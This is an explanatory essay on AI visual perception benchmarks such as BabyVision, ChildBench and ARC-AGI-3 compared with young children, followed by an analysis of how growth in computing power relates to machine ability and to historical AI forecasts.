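| Type of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Connect things joined by tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% |
| Find the same picture among similar ones | 80% | 14.7% |
| Count the blocks in a stack | 100% | 20.5% |
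| Find the way through a maze | 95% | 30% |
| Match a solid object with a view of it | 93.8% | 66.7% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% |

Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they lose the exact shapes when they turn the picture into words. In one puzzle, tangled lines joined a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A person would follow the cup's line by eye, but Gemini described its path in sentences, switched to another line at a crossing, and swapped two of the bins in its answer.

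The researchers also adapted 280 of the puzzles for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture instead of answering in words. The best of the three they tried got 18.3 per cent right, and none solved a single maze. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the programs and the scoring were different, but they give no sign that drawing alone solves the problem.

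### Whether larger models see better

*BabyVision* reports results for four sizes of one model family, Qwen3VL, which makes the effect of size easier to separate from other differences. The versions with 4, 8, 32 and 235 billion adjustable numbers scored 14.6, 13.1, 17.4 and 22.2 per cent. The largest was almost sixty times the size of the smallest but scored less than eight points higher. If each further sixtyfold increase added the same number of points, a model would have to be more than 10<sup>16</sup> times as large as the largest one to match the adults.

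An earlier study had found a similar weakness on a wider range of abilities. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2025) tested 230 models on the kind of basic knowledge children have very early, such as that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Larger models did better on advanced abilities but improved much less, or not at all, on the simplest ones.

Tan and colleagues found that size helped more. Larger models were generally more accurate on the six tasks, and two commercial models answered every mathematics question correctly in one part of the analysis. The exception was mental rotation, which requires telling which of two shapes is a turned copy of a third and which is its mirror image. All 22 models scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while the models did better with solid ones.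 The best commercial models also did not do very well at finding the missing picture in a pattern of nine.

The test conditions may have held the models back. Tan and colleagues shrank every picture to 512 by 512 pixels, and the three commercial models they tested (GPT-5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) were not the strongest available by the autumn of 2026.

The age of the models matters even more for ChildBench, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*. The test has 5,346 examples of ten tasks, including counting, spotting differences and tracking. Five-year-olds got 96 per cent right. The best model with 7 billion adjustable numbers got 52 per cent, even after the researchers gave it extra training. The study came out in March 2026, but the models it names are Gemini, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A model with 7 billion numbers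 is also tiny by current standards, as Kimi K3 has 400 times as many. The 44-point gap comes from a small model of an earlier generation, and without results from newer ones, nobody can say how much of it remains.

### The same puzzles in July

Newer results on BabyVision are very different. Kimi's announcement of K3 gives scores for five recent models on the puzzles. In the January tests, the models had only the picture and the question, but in July they could also write and run Python programs.

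| | January 2026 | July 2026, with Python |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | 34.4% (GPT-5.2) | 88.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus | 14.2% (Opus 4.5) | 81.2% (Opus 4.8) |
| Best model tested | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | 90.5% (Claude Fable 5) |

In six months, the gap between the best model and the adults shrank from 44 points to less than four. K3 scored 85.7 per cent. If training compute kept growing about 4.5-fold a year, it roughly doubled in that time. The slope within the Qwen family gives no reason to think that a doubling, or even a tenfold increase, could have narrowed the gap this much.

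The change in the rules must explain some of the improvement. A model with Python can enlarge a corner of the picture, measure two shapes or write a routine that follows a line from point to point. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the model writes code, a closed-off computer without internet access runs it, and the model gets back text or a new image. The benefit varies by test. In Kimi's table, Python raised K3's score from 94.3 to 97.8 per cent on a test of mathematics in pictures, and from 23 to 41 per cent on ZeroBench, a much harder visual test. The table has no BabyVision scores without Python, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the tool and how much from the model.

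Practice may also explain some of this. Chen and colleagues published the puzzles in January and had made another 1,400 by the same method to study the effect of training. By July, Meta listed BabyVision as one of its two vision tests. Companies tend to work on the tests they publish, which is why Brooks set none. Some of Moonshot's researchers helped design BabyVision, though two competitors score higher than K3 in its table. On Moonshot's own test of basic perception, which it ran without mentioning Python, all five models scored between 47 and 60 per cent. The company gives no human score for that test, so it is unclear whether a child would do better.

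None of the July scores come from the 20 puzzles the children did. Most models available in January 2026 did worse than three-year-olds on those puzzles, but that may not be true of models released since. No one has shown that the newer models match a six-year-old's visual perception when given only the picture.

One result in *ResVision* (2026) separates a model's ability from the effect of how the picture is presented to it. The paper describes a new method of resizing images and inspecting details while keeping track of the whole image. The researchers tried it with four models and averaged three runs of each. The first column below shows the results for models that received the puzzles in the usual way.

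| Type of BabyVision puzzle | Usual way | With ResVision |
|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 42% | 78% |
| Recognising patterns | 64% | 90% |
| Judging space and solid shapes | 40% | 68% |
| Tracking lines and paths | 40% | 51% |

Across all 388 puzzles, the score rose from about 44 to about 72 per cent. Much of what looked like poor reasoning was therefore a failure to give the model the picture's details in a usable form. Inspecting a picture piece by piece takes extra computing for each answer, but far less than training a larger model. Tracking improved least, which fits Gemini's trouble at the crossings.

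### Games without instructions

The children in Gopnik's laboratory tried things on the box to find out what made it play music. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes somewhat closer to this kind of experimenting than a fixed puzzle does. It consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to try things to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to the foundation, people can solve all the games.

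When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. These scores are comparable because the foundation ran the models with its own standard harness, the program that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

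So the same model failed more than a third of the test or almost none of it, depending on the software around it. A person who plays for an hour remembers what the red button did, but a model needs a good system of notes to do the same. Gopnik was probably right that choosing what to try is hard, since the March models had nearly all the factual knowledge one could want and still made almost no progress. Within six months a model overcame much of this difficulty, but in games with a handful of controls, which offer far fewer things to try than a kitchen offers a two-year-old.

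### What each explanation can claim

Progress in language abilities fits the case for computing power well. By the estimates given earlier, the training compute of leading models passed what a child's brain does in five years between 2018 and 2023. Over the same years, programs went from failing simple questions about everyday life to answering them easily. Moravec's dates were wrong by decades, but he had predicted that abilities would come once machines reached about the power of a brain. Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models do better on most children's tasks also supports his prediction. He did not foresee that most of the growth in training compute would come from higher spending. The timing also does not rule out the other explanations, because the training text and the transformer arrived in the same years.

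Results from 2026 give some support to the view that ideas were missing. ResVision and the better harness for ARC-AGI-3 each added almost 30 points or more, and neither involved training a larger model. Models in the Qwen family improved only slowly with size, which also suggests that better vision would come from something other than size. But all these ideas improved models that had already undergone enormous amounts of training. A better harness could not have turned ConceptNet into a program that learns games. None of this supports McCarthy's stronger belief that a computer of the 1970s would be enough with the right program.

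The third explanation's boldest prediction turned out to be wrong. Models learned to explain everyday behaviour, and later to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, before anyone had discovered how children choose their guesses, and without a childhood of handling things and talking to parents. But they learned from more text than any child could read, and that text already contained people's explanations. In early 2026, their weaknesses were mostly in things that people seldom write down, such as the path of one line among many or how a shape looks after half a turn.

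That order of progress, with language first and hands last, fits each of the explanations. Gopnik would expect it because programs have so much written language to learn from. Moravec would expect it because sight and movement need more computing than talk. Brooks and the psychologist Gary Marcus would attribute it to missing parts. Brooks quotes Marcus's list of abilities that he thinks engineers should build in, which includes ways to represent paths, obstacles and individual objects that last through time. A model that loses a line at a crossing seems to lack such a part. But a model that can write a line-following routine in Python does not need an engineer to build one in, and if the July scores came about that way, general training produced the missing part.

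## How to reason from growing hardware to machine ability

Each of the three explanations can account for part of what happened after 2015. How much each accounts for depends on how one infers growth in ability from growth in hardware, and a few small calculations show where that inference tends to go wrong.

### What "matching growth" would mean

A million-fold increase in computing power is meaningful because computing power has a true zero and equal units. An idle machine performs no operations per second, and the thousandth operation counts for as much as the first. Temperature in Celsius has equal units but no true zero, since its zero is the point where water freezes. Measured from absolute zero, a day at 20 degrees is therefore about 3.5 per cent hotter than a day at 10, not twice as hot.

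IQ has neither a true zero nor equal units. Test publishers set its average and spread, and they space the scores by fitting them to a bell curve, so going from 85 to 100 may not be as large a gain in intelligence as going from 130 to 145. Elo is a little better, because a gap of 100 points means the same expected score anywhere on the scale. But its zero is also arbitrary, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

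So the question of why human-like ability did not also grow a million-fold has no answer, because nobody has a scale on which it could have. We can still ask whether a machine does something better or worse than a three-year-old, since the answer stays the same however the scale is stretched. We can still state the puzzle of 1975 to 2015 using comparisons of this kind.

A change of scale can turn steady progress into an explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines rating chess programs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. A program that improves steadily reaches 1 and stops there. Replacing each rating *I* with 1/(1 − *I*) turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, and the rating becomes infinite at perfect play, although the program plays the same moves as before. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but he adds that in some contests a tiny advantage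 may decide everything.

### Exponential on one scale, linear on another

Two measures give opposite impressions of how fast recent language models are improving. The time horizon, from the testing organisation METR (2026), is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores on many tests into one number. The table compares two models that Anthropic released about ten weeks apart.

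| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 293 minutes | 719 minutes | 2.5 times as long |
| Capabilities index | 150 | 155 | 5 points |

The step from one version to the next was larger in minutes than the step from no ability to Opus 4.5, but on the index it was about a sixth of the 29 points gained since GPT-4 in March 2023.

Both impressions come from much the same progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went roughly with a doubling of the time horizon, so a gain of *x* points multiplies the horizon by about 2<sup>*x*/5</sup>. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, which corresponds to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. METR measured a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023, though the match is this close partly by luck, because the two periods differ. At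 this rate, if a model scores 130 points and has a time horizon of ten minutes, its successors would reach 144 points and 70 minutes after one year, and 158 points and eight hours after two.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any trend, which makes progress look roughly linear, though it has sped up. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved by 14 points a year on the index, while other models improved by 6. Progress sped up in this way on three of the study's four measures. Those three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and laboratories can easily train models. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

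Neither scale measures ability itself. Epoch AI fixed the units of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50, GPT-5's score would be 67 per cent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's instead of 15 per cent higher, so percentage differences on the index are meaningless. The index's equal steps also depend on the assumption that scores on every test rise along the same kind of S-shaped curve as models get better. A different curve could change the distances between models without changing their order.

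Minutes have a true zero, but a task that takes a person twice as long is not always twice as hard. A child who works out 7 × 8 on her fingers may take thirty times as long as an adult who remembers it, but few people would call the adult thirty times as able. A model's time horizon also depends on which tasks are in the test. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time shortened from 165 days to 131.

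Exponential growth can also be very slow. Felten's example for Princeton CITP is a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. Its balance grows exponentially but takes seventy years to double.

### A million-fold growth with nothing to show for it

A threshold is the level of an input below which an ability does not appear. Suppose that some ability needs a machine that performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, and that the machines of 1975 perform 10<sup>6</sup>. If their speed doubles every two years, they reach 10<sup>12</sup> by 2015. Computing power has grown a million-fold, but the ability is still absent because the machines are a hundred times too slow. Another hundredfold increase takes about thirteen years, so the ability appears around 2028.

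If an ability requires a hundred-million-fold growth in computing power and machines reach that level in 2028, then a million-fold growth by 2015 covers six of the eight orders of magnitude needed. Machines would still have scored zero on a test of the ability every year up to 2015. The last hundredfold growth contributed no more than any earlier hundredfold, but someone who studied only the years from 2015 to 2028 would credit it with the whole result, and someone looking back from 2015 would conclude that the million-fold growth had achieved nothing.

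Expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem, suddenly became good business in the 1980s. One of them configured orders for a computer maker and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, cites a 1984 magazine article in which the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank contended that these systems relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques, which had become practical only because computing got cheaper.

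*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a physical threshold that Enrico Fermi's team crossed in Chicago in 1942. The team stacked layers of uranium and graphite bricks into a pile, and each new layer raised *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron gave rise to. Once *k* exceeds 1, the chain reaction grows instead of dying out. Fermi had calculated that the pile would cross this point between layers 56 and 57. His team held the reaction back with control rods, then slowly drew one out. With *k* at only 1.0006, the neutron count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before they shut the pile down.

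The neutron count in a pile rises measurably before the pile crosses the threshold. As long as *k* is below 1, each stray neutron leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in all, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The chess example used the same formula, but here it counts real particles. Fermi could watch the neutron count settle at a higher level each time the rod moved. An observer who checked only whether the pile could keep itself going would have seen no progress over 56 layers.

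Yudkowsky does not claim that intelligence works like uranium. He points out that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate the threshold, while nobody understands nearly as well how thinking ability depends on resources. This is the weakness of threshold arguments about AI, because if nobody knows the threshold, people can explain any failure by saying the machines are still too slow. The argument becomes testable when someone names the threshold in advance, as Moravec did, or finds an underlying measure that improves steadily, such as the robot's error rate on each movement of tying a shoelace.

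### When each input needs the other

Machine ability depends on both computing power and the quality of programs, so it matters how the two combine. Suppose that both started at 1 in 1975, and that by 2015 computing power had grown a million-fold and the quality of programs tenfold, a figure used only for illustration. The last two columns show what ability would be if one of the inputs then grew another tenfold.

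| How the inputs combine | Ability in 2015 | With ten times the computing power | With programs ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scarcer input sets the limit | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| They multiply, with equal weight | about 3,200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Either can replace the other | about 500,000 | about 5 million | about 500,000 |

In the first row, ability equals the smaller of the two numbers, so nearly all the extra computing power is wasted. In the second, it equals the square root of one input times the square root of the other, or 1,000 × 3.16. The square roots ensure that doubling both inputs doubles ability instead of quadrupling it. In the third, ability is the average of the two inputs. Anyone who predicts ability directly from a graph of hardware assumes something close to this.

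"Ability" in the table needs a scale with a true zero, which no measure of intelligence has, so a plain count, such as puzzles solved per hour, is a better way to think of it. The last two columns are more useful because they show that people who agree on all the growth figures can still disagree completely about what to work on next.

Real programs behave in more than one of these ways. Many, such as chess programs, make good use of extra time. Hutter notes that some can reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined search and planning problems. On more realistic problems, usually ones that involve learning, they level off before reaching it. Grasp, the 1996 program that solved only three more problems on a computer twenty years newer, came close to the pattern in the first row.

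Muehlhauser reports that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reasoned similarly about brains in 1963. Shannon wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, his figure for the number of neurons in a brain, nobody would know how to connect them. Minsky and Schank thought cheaper computing had made expert systems practical, but they expected really significant advances to come only from breakthroughs in programming.

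The scarcer input can change over time. Suppose that the programs of 1975 were good enough to use a machine a thousand times as fast as any that existed. Suppose also that, as before, computing power grew a million-fold and the programs improved tenfold over the forty years, each at a steady rate. Computing power sets the limit for the first 24 years, and ability rises about 4,000-fold. From 1999 the programs set the limit, so ability rises only two-and-a-half-fold by 2015, while computing power grows another 250-fold. In that case, Moravec would have been right about the years before 1999 and McCarthy about the years after.

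Experience is a third input, and it does not arrive any faster when the processor is faster. Hutter expects that more time to reflect on each observation would still improve an agent's decisions. He suspects, less confidently, that there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. The smallest of the three inputs limits ability, and a faster processor increases only one of them. This corresponds to the table's explanation that children learn differently.

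### What forty years without success can tell

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. One starts with a probability for each view, called the prior, and multiplies it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that view is true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated probabilities, called posteriors, which add up to 1. The evidence here is that nobody had built a machine with a young child's abilities by 2015. The numbers in the calculation are illustrative.

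| View | Prior | Chance of no such machine by 2015 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power was short | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Ideas were short | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| The machines of 1975 were enough, and the programs were within reach | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The view that 1975 machines and programs within reach would be enough had a one in five chance of being right, and forty years without success reduce that to one in twenty. The failure hardly helps to choose between the other two views, because it was likely under both. Its probability was 0.95 under one and 0.90 under the other, a ratio of only 1.06. It would take about twenty independent pieces of evidence this weak to make one view three times as likely as the other.

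In 1961, according to Muehlhauser, Minsky doubted that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, but he still thought it possible. That now looks very unlikely. The Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone from 2015, is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704, and no phone had a child's abilities either.

McCarthy is harder to place because his forecast can be read in two ways. He thought the machines were fast enough, but a 1977 article quotes him as expecting AI to take "five to 500 years". If every year in that range was equally likely, the chance of no success by 2015 was 93 per cent, so the long failure hardly counts against him, and he belongs with the people who thought the field lacked ideas. But if every doubling of the wait was equally likely, so that a wait of five to ten years was as likely as one of 200 to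 400, the chance was only 56 per cent, and the failure counts noticeably against him.

Some of the illustrative numbers matter more than others. Someone who thought the machines of 1975 were powerful enough might say that programming is slow work and put the chance of failure at 0.5 instead of 0.2. The posterior for that view would then be 0.12, which is far from ruling it out. If the priors of the other two views are changed to 0.5 for computing power and 0.3 for ideas, their posteriors are about 0.61 and 0.34, so anyone who favoured computing power in 1975 would still favour it in 2015.

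The calculation also requires views that cannot be true together. It would be reasonable to add the view that both were short and the view that a child's way of learning was missing. These two views also predict the failure, so the record cannot distinguish them from the first two.

A result can help decide between the two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose someone ran the ideas of 1976, unchanged, on a machine a billion times as powerful, as in McCarthy's example. Suppose also that the chance of success was 0.6 if only computing power had been missing and 0.05 if ideas had been missing. After a success, the computing-power view would be about thirteen times as likely as the ideas view, and after a failure the ideas view would be more than twice as likely as the other. Either result would be stronger evidence than the forty years of waiting, but even after 2015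 no laboratory reported a clean version of this experiment.

### Reading too much into hardware, and too little

Forecasters have often predicted machine ability directly from hardware. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts of human-level AI. Only three, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, date from between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it reached an estimate of the brain's computing power.

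The mathematician I. J. Good had reasoned in a similar way from animals in 1962. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than the baby. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. In 1970 he moved the date for a machine far more intelligent than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years. His argument is weak in the step from lizard to baby, because it assumes that spending more money would be enough to get from one to the other.

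Nobody knows how ability grows with computing power. Yudkowsky describes an argument that most interesting tasks in computer science need exponentially more computing power for steady gains. Against this, he observes that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified, and it concerns evolutionary time rather than computing power. Still, it is a reason not to assume that minds improve with computing power in the same way that chess programs do.

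The best-known failed forecasts had less to do with hardware than with ideas. Hype about human-level AI seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, and the histories Muehlhauser read suggest that researchers underestimated how hard intelligence would be to understand. Some believed that understanding great chess would reveal the core of all intelligent behaviour. Many expected to learn within a few years how people think.

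Later writers have also exaggerated some of these forecasts. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings or face-to-face contact, which come close to two of Brooks's four goals. A 1970 article in *Life*, which also gets Turing's first name wrong, reported that Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this.

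Concluding from these forty years that hardware does not matter would be the opposite mistake. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, while 42 per cent expected it to take more than fifty. Muehlhauser finds that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems. For much of the period, experts made few confident forecasts that could have failed.

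The forecasts are not independent evidence either. Eighteen of the 65 come from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 come from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Because the futurists discussed the subject with one another, their forecasts are closer to one independent forecast than to 18. The collection may also be unrepresentative, because it contains the forecasts that were easy to find.

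A valid criticism of existing programs can be mistaken for a limit on what computers can do. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day in a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Muehlhauser considers his criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", though other passages in the report make clear that he meant a computer programmed with those methods. A reader who took him literally would have concluded that no amount of computing power or new programming could help.

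Shannon came closer to avoiding both mistakes. In 1961 he thought that computers would need a different design for tasks such as recognising patterns, and that this might take very deep insights. Two years later he warned that extending the past in a straight line underestimates exponential growth, and that trends cannot predict sudden inventions. He too was probably too hopeful about hardware. He expected it to be ready if someone solved the theoretical problem within a few years, but by most estimates of the brain's computing power, it was not ready for decades.

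Muehlhauser also asks what he would have believed in the 1950s and 1960s. He thinks he might well have believed the hype if he had read for less than fifteen hours and had mostly optimistic experts to talk to. After more than forty hours of reading, he thinks he would probably have come to share Shannon's doubts. He says he cannot be certain, because he now reads Dreyfus knowing what happened over the next fifty years.
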